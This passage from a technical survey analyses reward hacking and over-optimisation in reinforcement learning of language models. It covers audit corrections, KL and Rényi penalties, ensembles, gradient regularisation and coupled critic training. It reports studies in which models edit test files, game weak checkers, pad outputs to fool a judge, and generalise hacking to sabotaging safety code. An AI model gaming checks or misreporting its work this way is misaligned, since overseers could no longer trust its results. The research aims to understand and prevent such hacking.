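Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them from the record alone. Swapping the labels "right" and "hack" on every accepted answer would leave the record unchanged, so any prediction a monitor makes about a given accepted answer has at least a 50% chance of being wrong under one of the two labelings. No rule that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer right answers, because an update that reduces only hacks under one labeling reduces only right answers under the other.

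These results rule out guarantees that hold for every possible labeling, but not a monitor that uses knowledge of the task, such as that a solution shouldn't edit its own tests. The results also apply to KL penalties. Such a penalty preserves the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers, so in the table's example, a weak penalty toward the starting policy would hold the hacked share at 60% instead of letting it rise toward 100%. It wouldn't remove the hacks already present at the start.

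### Breaking the tie with audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is right. The simplest correction that Moya and colleagues consider subtracts $\lambda\nabla p_{H_A}$ from the update, where $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the hacks that audits have found. This is equivalent to training with a reward of $1-\lambda$ instead of 1 for those hacks. Right answers then have a strictly higher reward than those hacks, and mixtures of the two are no longer rest points.

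Because answers share parameters, making hacks less likely can also make right answers less likely. The paper's main method, projected audit correction, therefore removes the correction's component along $\nabla p$, the gradient of the acceptance probability. The correction then leaves the growth rate of acceptance unchanged, so any probability it removes from hacks goes to right answers.

The theorem behind it makes three assumptions. The group probabilities must be smooth, with both right answers and hacks present. Audits must cover every hack that the policy can produce during the run. And the correction must stay strong enough, in the sense that the squared length of the projected hack gradient, divided by $p$, is at least $\kappa q$ for some constant $\kappa > 0$. If $D$ is an upper bound on the uncorrected $\dot z$, then

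$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\bigl(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\bigr).$$

The starting share decays exponentially, and what remains depends on how strongly the reward pushes toward hacks relative to the correction. The third assumption is hard to check in advance because it concerns policies that training hasn't reached yet.

On the digit task, the correction gave 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited, compared with 2.2% for plain GRPO. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 audits per run, gave 95.2%. Without the projection, final correctness was slightly higher, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with partial auditing, but learning was slower. After five rounds, the fully audited runs reached 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. All the audits used exact labels, which are easy to compute for this task but hard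 to obtain for most others.

Other ways of breaking the tie also help. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten rescued most runs that had stalled, but runs in which accuracy collapsed needed it on every second step. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), training on an exploitable checker alone quickly produced hacking. Adding a second reward, learned from human demonstrations, kept hacking minimal even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained hacks.

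### Hacking in training runs

In recent experiments, reward hacking was sometimes still growing when training stopped, and sometimes it had levelled off or never grown. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of continued growth. The model's task is to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the rule gives the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. A stricter checker renames the trains before testing the rule, which makes such lists fail.

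A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps against each of two checkers, one weak and one strict. When it trained against the weak checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The weak checker's reward then kept climbing while the strict checker's levelled off, and at the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 and still widening. Training against the strict checker produced almost no gap. Reward hacking in the narrow sense would require the strict checker's reward to fall. Here it only levelled off, so the result shows a growing share of reward earned by hacking. A comparison of released models also suggests that longer training leads to more hacking. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts of this kind on 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning, took 13.

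Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, observed hacking that levelled off. Their models had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but could also pass by editing the test file or the problem itself. Only two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then gave models supervised training on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to be hacks. After that, several models that had not learned to hack before did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking on 96% of problems when it gave its most likely answer and on 85% when it sampled.

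Removing the hacks from the supervised data kept hacking near zero throughout later training. Reducing the reward for detected hacks kept the hacking rate below 20% and let true performance recover. These penalties applied during reinforcement learning, so the result shows that they can prevent hacking from becoming dominant, but not that they can undo it afterwards.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training on the true reward brought the hacking rate down to 3%, but the model kept the underlying capability. So the behaviour was largely reversible, though the model may have remained closer to hacking than one that had never learned how. Hacking can also spread to other settings. Khalifa and colleagues summarise work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which Claude models that learned to hack programming tasks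 went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated settings. Whether hacking spreads in this way is a separate question from whether its rate on the original task had settled.

Zhang's own experiment is the best evidence that a repeated error doesn't always take over. It compared training on the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with training on a much larger set of tests for the same problems. The original tests inflated the reward by about 8 points, and in the main model family roughly half of the programs counted as falsely accepted were really wrong. Yet the share of such programs was at its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow over 400 steps, or over 800. Accuracy on new problems, scored with the larger test set, was only 0.2 points lower after training on the original tests.

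The growth equation plausibly explains this. These programs were honest attempts with bugs, and they shared little that training could reinforce. If the network treats them much like correct answers, $s_H$ and $s_G$ are nearly equal and the hacked share barely moves. Zhang's models all had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find more systematic exploits.

Egashira and colleagues found both patterns in one task, solving addition problems. Their checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and otherwise reasoned much as before, so accuracy stalled below the level reached with an error-free checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, invented the output and lost almost all its accuracy. When the checker instead accepted approximately correct sums, it was accepting nearly every wrong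 answer by about step 50. Rewards then hardly differed between answers, and accuracy stopped improving.

### One endpoint or many?

A perfect tie between hacks and right answers is a special case. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the shortcut earns more. They add a reward for a side goal, such as brevity, to the reward for correctness. A short guess always earns the brevity reward, while a serious attempt at a hard problem earns the correctness reward only some of the time. They prove that the average GRPO update then leads to the short guess from every starting point, even one that strongly favours serious attempts. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B solved 22% of problems in four tries when trained on the summed reward, and 58% when brevity was rewarded only for correct answers.

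The same argument applies to a single flawed checker if the policy chooses between strategies rather than individual answers. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability $\rho$ and a hack always passes. A right answer still gets the same reward as a hack, but the hacking strategy's average reward is $1-\rho$ higher than the honest strategy's. If training can't raise $\rho$ to 1, hacking is the only attractor. This fits Helff and colleagues' finding that 458 of the 498 shortcuts they counted were in the harder half of their tasks.

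The outcome of a real run can still depend on its starting point, because escaping from a small hacking probability $s$ takes about $1/((1-\rho)s)$ units of ODE time. With $\rho = 0.5$, that is 200 units if $s = 0.01$. If $s$ is one in a million, it is two million units, and the run will almost certainly end before then. A few hacks in the supervised data can therefore determine whether the trained model hacks or appears safe.

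Khalifa and colleagues varied the proportion of hacks in supervised data sets of equal size, and the results depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% whether 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks. The proportion changed only how quickly it got there, which is consistent with a single attractor. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest proportion and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger two, as one would expect if the endpoint depended on the start. But Qwen's rates may still have been drifting, because a slow drift can look like a plateau. In the table's example, reward changes by less than one percentage point between times 65 and 560, while more than half of the remaining right answers disappear.

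Hacking is therefore well described as a "fixed point" only when the hack reliably earns more than the policy's honest attempts. If they earn the same, the rest points form a continuum of mixtures, and where the policy ends up depends on the starting mixture and how answers share parameters. None of these mixtures is an attractor, because the reward doesn't reverse a small shift in the share of hacked answers. So even a modest penalty on known hacks can move the policy toward right answers, provided the policy still produces some.

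## Does over-optimisation of a learned reward model happen at the end of training or on the way there?

A learned reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so its mistakes rarely produce exact ties. Training against it usually improves the answers at first. Later the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, a pattern known as over-optimisation. When this happens, the run reaches its best policy partway through, and the policy it ends with depends on when it stops.

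### A peak partway through the run

To observe this pattern, researchers must measure the true quality of answers at many points in a run, and human comparisons are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a policy on a proxy's score, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

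Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta'\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are constants for a given proxy. The slope is $\alpha-\beta'-\beta'\log d$, which is zero at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta'-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta' d^*.$$

The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta'}$, which is $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance at the peak, $d^*$. If distance and gain are each divided by their values at the peak, the curve is $u(1-\log u)$ for every proxy, where $u = d/d^*$. For best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, Gao and colleagues fitted $d(\alpha-\beta' d)$ with separate constants. The same scaling turns that curve into $u(2-u)$.

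| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 85% | 75% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | Below zero |

Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this curve, a run that stops slightly before or after the peak loses little of the peak gain, while a run twice as long as the ideal one keeps 61% of it and one 2.7 times as long keeps none.

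Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta'$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. The KL divergence at the peak grows exponentially with $\alpha/\beta'$. If that ratio rose from 3 to 4, to take made-up values, the peak would move to 7.4 times the KL divergence and the gain there would double. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

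### What later measurements changed

The curve also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't remove the decline.

The main revision concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. The true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more true reward than

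$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from an entropy inequality, which bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Minimising over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest. About $2pM$ of those answers suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal variables is, on average, at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. A KL budget far beyond $\log(pM)$ is therefore useless. Extra data raise the second limit slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

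Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. The first two fit almost equally well for that proxy, but tests on the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. All these experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy.

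The theory explains why true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. A decline requires a proxy with more harmful errors.

### One path, many stopping places

With a fixed reference and unnormalised rewards, KL-penalised training has its rest point at the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. As $\beta$ decreases, these rest points trace out a path of policies. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$, and let $v$ be the true reward and $r$ the proxy reward. For one prompt, differentiating along the path gives

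$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[v]}{d\lambda} = \text{Cov}(v,r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\lambda} = \text{Var}(r).$$

The proxy reward therefore never falls as the penalty weakens. The true reward rises only while its covariance with the proxy reward, measured over the answers the policy currently gives, is positive. It peaks where that covariance reaches zero.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2, but only the good answer has any true value. The rest points are:

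| Penalty $\beta$ | KL divergence | Mean proxy reward | Good answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.29 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 62% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.56 | 39% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.00 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, training can converge as the theorems predict and still end at a policy that produces almost nothing but exploits. With this penalty, the policy converges to a point beyond the peak in true reward, so the run passes the peak before it converges.

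Under the replicator equation with a KL penalty, a run that starts at the reference policy has

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta},$$

and without a penalty $\lambda(t) = t$. Every run therefore follows the same path, and the penalty determines only how far along it the run can go. Stopping an unpenalised run at time $t$ gives the same policy as training to convergence with a penalty of $1/t$. (Gradient steps on separate logits take a different path, because they raise rare answers more slowly, so the exploit would take over later.)

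Gao and colleagues found much the same in real training. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence, not on the strength of the penalty, and they described the penalty's effect as "akin to early stopping". At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds, developers still need an independent measure of quality to choose either the penalty or the stopping time.

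### When the errors have heavy tails

The path exists only if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy is finite. A heavy-tailed reward violates this condition because $P(r>x)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so $e^{sx}\,P(r>x)\to\infty$ as $x\to\infty$ for every $s>0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

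Their construction takes all answers with a proxy reward above a threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean reward, and for large $t$ the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}.$$

Suppose the tail is $P(r>t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$. At $t = 10{,}000$, answers scoring above $t$ used to appear once in a trillion samples and now appear once in a thousand, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, $P(r>t) = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence is about 10 at either threshold. If the extreme scores are errors and true quality is light-tailed, the policy gains almost no true reward, because it behaves as before on nearly every answer.

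The proxy reward is $r = v + x$, where $v$ is the true reward and $x$ is the error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if $v$ and $x$ are independent and light-tailed, and $v$ has no upper bound, the true reward at the penalised optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. Reweighting by $e^{\lambda(v+x)} = e^{\lambda v}e^{\lambda x}$ keeps $v$ and $x$ independent, so $\text{Cov}(v,r) = \text{Var}(v)$. This is positive, so by the covariance formula the true reward has no peak.

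Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that average zero at every quality level are not enough. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then can't push the expected quality beyond one standard deviation above average. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but the selection favours the best answers within that band, so the limit is one.)

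To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found none that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and less than 0.03 points of reward. Since light tails and independence together rule out a peak, they think the decline that Gao and colleagues measured probably comes from dependence between error and quality, as with the exploit in the table above.

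The tails of the reward distribution can also depend on how hard the policy searches for high rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with raw token sequences, the rewards became heavy-tailed. Under a KL penalty, the score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

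They propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which reacts more strongly to large increases in an answer's probability. The version of order 2 is

$$D_2 = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\right].$$

In the power-law example with $t = 10{,}000$, the Rényi divergence is about 13.8, while the KL divergence is 0.02. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, but this doesn't guarantee any improvement in true reward.

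In one experiment, researchers raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to create heavy tails, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for up to 1,500 GRPO steps. The score from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. All runs used $\beta = 1$, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

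### Stopping early with a guarantee

Early stopping can be provably safe if developers know how wrong the proxy reward might be. The argument is geometric and also applies to multi-step tasks. Expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and the possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explain that over-optimisation occurs when training reaches a face on which the proxy and true rewards disagree.

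This picture leads to a stopping rule. If the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors is at most $\theta$, counting only directions in which the policy can move, then a step at angle $\phi$ to the proxy reward is at an angle of at most $\phi+\theta$ to the true reward. The step must therefore increase the true reward whenever $\phi+\theta$ is below 90°. Early in training the policy can often move almost straight along the proxy reward. When it reaches a face and has to move along it, $\phi$ grows, and training should stop once $\phi$ reaches $90° - \theta$.

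The rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle $\theta$, so it can be very cautious. In the three-answer example, subtracting each reward's average leaves $(-1, 0, 1)$ for the proxy and $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$ for the true reward. These vectors are at 90° to each other, so the rule allows no training, even though the right amount would raise the share of good answers from 10% to 62%. The rule also requires knowing $\theta$, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

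### Occupancy penalties and ensembles

A KL penalty on individual actions can miss large changes in what a policy eventually does, just as a driver who takes one wrong turn may end up in a different city. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in state occupancy, or how much time the policy spends in each situation. Kwa and colleagues credit them with showing that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, but add that one on occupancy still fails for heavy-tailed rewards.

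The change probably matters more for agents than for single answers. In a single answer from a language model, the final state is the whole text, and the per-token KL penalties add up, on average, to the divergence between distributions over whole texts. Any such penalty also needs a good reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies tasks without one and uses preferences to correct the reward instead.

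Ensembles address the reward model's errors directly. Developers train several reward models and use their average score, or a more pessimistic one such as the lowest. If each of $m$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. A pessimistic score has a similar weakness, since it lowers the reward only where the models disagree. If all of them overrate long answers, the policy can still exploit that error. This fits with Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, who conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

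### Changing the path

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that methods don't always follow the same path, so the choice of method can matter as well as the stopping place. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. In theory, this is equivalent to a weaker fixed penalty. But the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no strength of fixed penalty matched them. The gain was about as large on a second model, half as large on a third and absent on a fourth.

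Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller gradients. When they trained for long enough between resets, the gradient norm fell, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Their theoretical explanation is that reward models are often wrong at sharp peaks, where similar answers get very different scores. If true quality varies smoothly, at least one of those scores must be wrong. The proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so it doesn't cover language models directly.

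They then penalised the gradient explicitly. Subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla J\|^2$ from the objective $J$ changes the mean field from $\nabla J$ to

$$(I-\gamma H)\,\nabla J,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Every rest point of the original equation is still a rest point, whereas a KL penalty moves it. What changes is the route. On a two-answer prompt where one answer scores $\Delta$ more than the other and has probability $p$, the logit's speed becomes

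$$\Delta\,p(1-p)\bigl[1-\gamma\Delta\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\bigr].$$

While the higher-scoring answer is still in the minority, the penalty slows its rise, and slows it more when $\Delta$ is larger. This holds back a rare exploit with a huge score, but it would hold back a rare correct answer too.

The method estimates the extra term by computing the gradient at two nearby parameter settings. This lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. Ackermann and colleagues compared the method with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The win rate in the table below is how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

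| Training reward and measure of quality | Parameters | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, win rate | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, win rate | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based checker, GSM8K accuracy | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based checker, GSM8K accuracy | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
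| Language-model judge, GSM8K accuracy | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, GSM8K accuracy | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last two rows are also relevant to rubric-based rewards, where a language model grades answers against written criteria. The judge saw the correct answer and graded each response for correctness from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the smaller model's grades rose sharply while its accuracy peaked early and then fell, as it filled its responses with brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's accuracy was 37.5% before training and 1.9% at the end. These runs used small judges and a single criterion, so they are weak evidence of how well a strong judge with a detailed rubric would resist over-optimisation.

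The gradient norm rose as this hacking began, so it could serve as a warning sign, but only for sharp errors. If a judge gives high scores to a broad class of bad answers, the policy can settle on those answers with a small gradient. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could then encourage reward hacking.

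## What happens when the reward model or critic is trained at the same time as the policy?

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and in iterated RLHF developers also retrain the reward model on the policy's own answers. Each learner's updates then depend on the other's current parameters. The ODE method still applies if we treat both sets of parameters as one vector, but the combined mean field is usually not the gradient of any objective, so the parameters can cycle. The learners' relative speed affects whether they settle but doesn't change where the rest points are, so they can still settle on a bad policy.

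### One fast learner and one slow one

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $w$ those of the critic or reward model. With noise terms $\xi$ and $\zeta$, the updates are

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + a_n[h(\theta_n,w_n)+\xi_{n+1}], \qquad w_{n+1} = w_n + b_n[g(\theta_n,w_n)+\zeta_{n+1}].$$

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed pairs of coupled updates through a "singular" ODE, in which one variable moves infinitely faster than the other. The policy's step size $a_n$ and the other learner's step size $b_n$ must both satisfy the usual conditions, and $a_n/b_n$ must tend to 0. For example, with $a_n = 1/n$ and $b_n = n^{-0.6}$, the policy's step size is about 1/250 of the other learner's after a million updates.

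While $w$ moves a noticeable distance, $\theta$ barely moves, so $w$ follows $\dot w = g(\theta,w)$ as if $\theta$ were constant. Suppose that for every $\theta$ this equation has a single rest point $w^*(\theta)$ that attracts all solutions and varies smoothly with $\theta$. If the parameters stay bounded, $w_n - w^*(\theta_n)$ goes to zero. The policy's updates then behave as if the other learner had already settled, and the pair reduces to one ODE:

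$$\dot\theta = h(\theta, w^*(\theta)).$$

If the ratio of step sizes stays constant instead, this reduction isn't available, and both variables remain in the equation.

### How two learners can end up in a cycle

Suppose $x$ measures how much longer the policy's answers are than people want, with negative values for answers that are too short, and $y$ is the reward model's penalty on length. A made-up but simple pair of equations is

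$$\dot x = x - x^3 - y, \qquad \dot y = \kappa\,(2x-y).$$

A deviation in length reinforces itself at first, but the cubic term limits extreme lengths. Retraining moves the penalty toward $2x$. The constant $\kappa = b_n/a_n$ is the reward model's speed relative to the policy's. For every $\kappa$, the only rest point is $x=y=0$, where the length is right.

Near that point, a deviation grows if $\kappa<1$ and shrinks if $\kappa>1$. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the pair circles the rest point, and the length swings by roughly $\sqrt{4(1-\kappa)/3}$ in each direction:

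| Reward model's relative speed $\kappa$ | Long-run behaviour | Swing in length |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Long plateaus with sudden jumps | ±1.15 |
| 0.5 | Steady cycle | ±0.8 |
| 0.9 | Small cycle | ±0.4 |
| 2 | Spirals in to the rest point | 0 |
| 10 | Settles without spiralling | 0 |

The cycle arises because the penalty lags behind the policy. By the time the penalty has adjusted to the long answers, the policy is already shortening them, and the outdated penalty pushes it past the right length. Shrinking both learners' steps in proportion doesn't help, because $\kappa$ stays the same.

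Making the policy the fast learner doesn't work here either, because for any fixed penalty between −0.38 and 0.38, the policy's equation has two stable lengths, one too long and one too short, so $x$ has no single value to settle at. In other problems, either order works. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) swaps the usual speeds of the policy and critic, proves that the swapped method also converges, and finds it about as accurate as the original.

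### The critic in PPO

Actor–critic methods usually have the critic learn faster than the policy. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000) analysed a critic whose prediction is linear in given features. In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, they proved convergence results for such methods and showed which features the critic should ideally have. The policy gradient is an average of $Q\,\nabla\log\pi$, where $Q$ is the expected future reward after an action. Only the part of $Q$ that is a linear combination of the entries of $\nabla\log\pi$ affects this average. A critic with those entries among its features can therefore get the rest of $Q$ wrong without biasing the gradient.

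For a language model, PPO's critic $V_w$ predicts the final reward from a partial answer. PPO estimates each token's advantage from the differences between successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $s_t$ is the partial answer, $r_t$ is any reward given at that token, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ all later predictions cancel, so the advantage is the actual reward minus $V_w(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. At smaller $\lambda$ the advantages are less noisy, but the critic's errors change the policy's mean field.

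Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analyse this loop with finite step sizes, clipping and several updates per batch. Their central quantity is a coupling coefficient $\rho$. For an answer of $H$ tokens without discounting, it is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\text{policy step size}}{\text{critic step size}}\right)^2\bigl(1-\lambda^{H-1}\bigr)^2.$$

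If $\rho<1$, the policy's average squared gradient and the critic's average squared error are each bounded by a sum of error terms divided by $1-\rho$, so feedback between the learners amplifies every source of error. Halving the policy's step size cuts $\rho$ to a quarter. The choice of $\lambda$ can matter even more. For a 100-token answer, $1-\lambda^{H-1}$ is 0.99 at $\lambda=0.95$, 0.09 at $\lambda=0.999$ and zero at $\lambda=1$.

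Clipping and reused batches leave an error that more updates alone don't remove. Su and colleagues make both bounds go to zero as the total number of updates $T$ grows by using policy steps of order $T^{-3/5}$, critic steps of order $T^{-2/5}$, larger batches, and less policy movement per batch. The errors then shrink like $T^{-2/5}$, so reducing them tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates.

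The theorem covers a fixed reward and shows only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen at a poor policy. It assumes that the critic can represent the true values exactly, and it leaves out the normalisation of advantages that many implementations use. It also assumes a minimum probability for every token, which is at most 1 in 100,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Unless a tighter limit on probability ratios is available, one error term contains the inverse square of this minimum, which is at least ten billion. The result therefore explains how the step sizes interact but gives no usable numbers for a language model. The condition $\rho \ge 1$ also does not imply that training diverges. In an eight-step test problem, Su and colleagues found that critic errors distorted clipped updates about five times as much with a slow critic as with a fast one.

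### The missing term in iterated RLHF

Once the critic is accurate, updates move the policy toward higher expected reward, which doesn't depend on the critic. But the reward model determines the objective, so retraining it changes what the policy is optimized for.

Let $J(\theta,w)$ be the policy's expected score under reward model $w$, minus the KL penalty. Let $L(\theta,w)$ be the reward model's loss on answers from policy $\theta$, and $w^*(\theta)$ the parameters that minimise it. After retraining, the policy's score is $F(\theta) = J(\theta,w^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives

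$$\nabla F = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \left(\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}.$$

Gauthier and colleagues call the second part the parameter-steering gradient. It describes how a change in the policy changes the data, which changes the reward model, which in turn changes the policy's score. Ordinary training treats the reward model as constant and follows only $\partial J/\partial\theta$. If the reward model learns quickly, the two-timescale reduction is accurate, but the reduced ODE still lacks the steering term, so its rest points are generally not maxima of $F$.

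To calculate the missing term, Gauthier and colleagues differentiate the condition $\partial L/\partial w = 0$, which holds at $w^*(\theta)$:

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\nabla^2_{ww}L\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{w\theta}L.$$

This requires the matrix of second derivatives to be invertible, so the analysis assumes that $L$ is strongly convex in $w$, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Strong convexity also gives the reward model a single best fit for each policy, as the two-timescale theorem requires of the fast learner.

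Maximising $F$ means maximising average true quality minus the KL penalty if the reward model learns from true quality scores $U$ by least squares and can add a constant to all its predictions. At the best fit, its average error on the policy's answers is zero, since otherwise a different constant would fit better. The policy's average score therefore equals its average true quality, even if the reward model is badly wrong about individual answers. When the reward model learns from preference comparisons, as it normally does in RLHF, the constant cancels and this equality no longer holds. A policy that maximises $F$ might then gain by steering the reward model toward inflated scores, so the case for the correction is weaker.

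### Alignment collapse in a linear example

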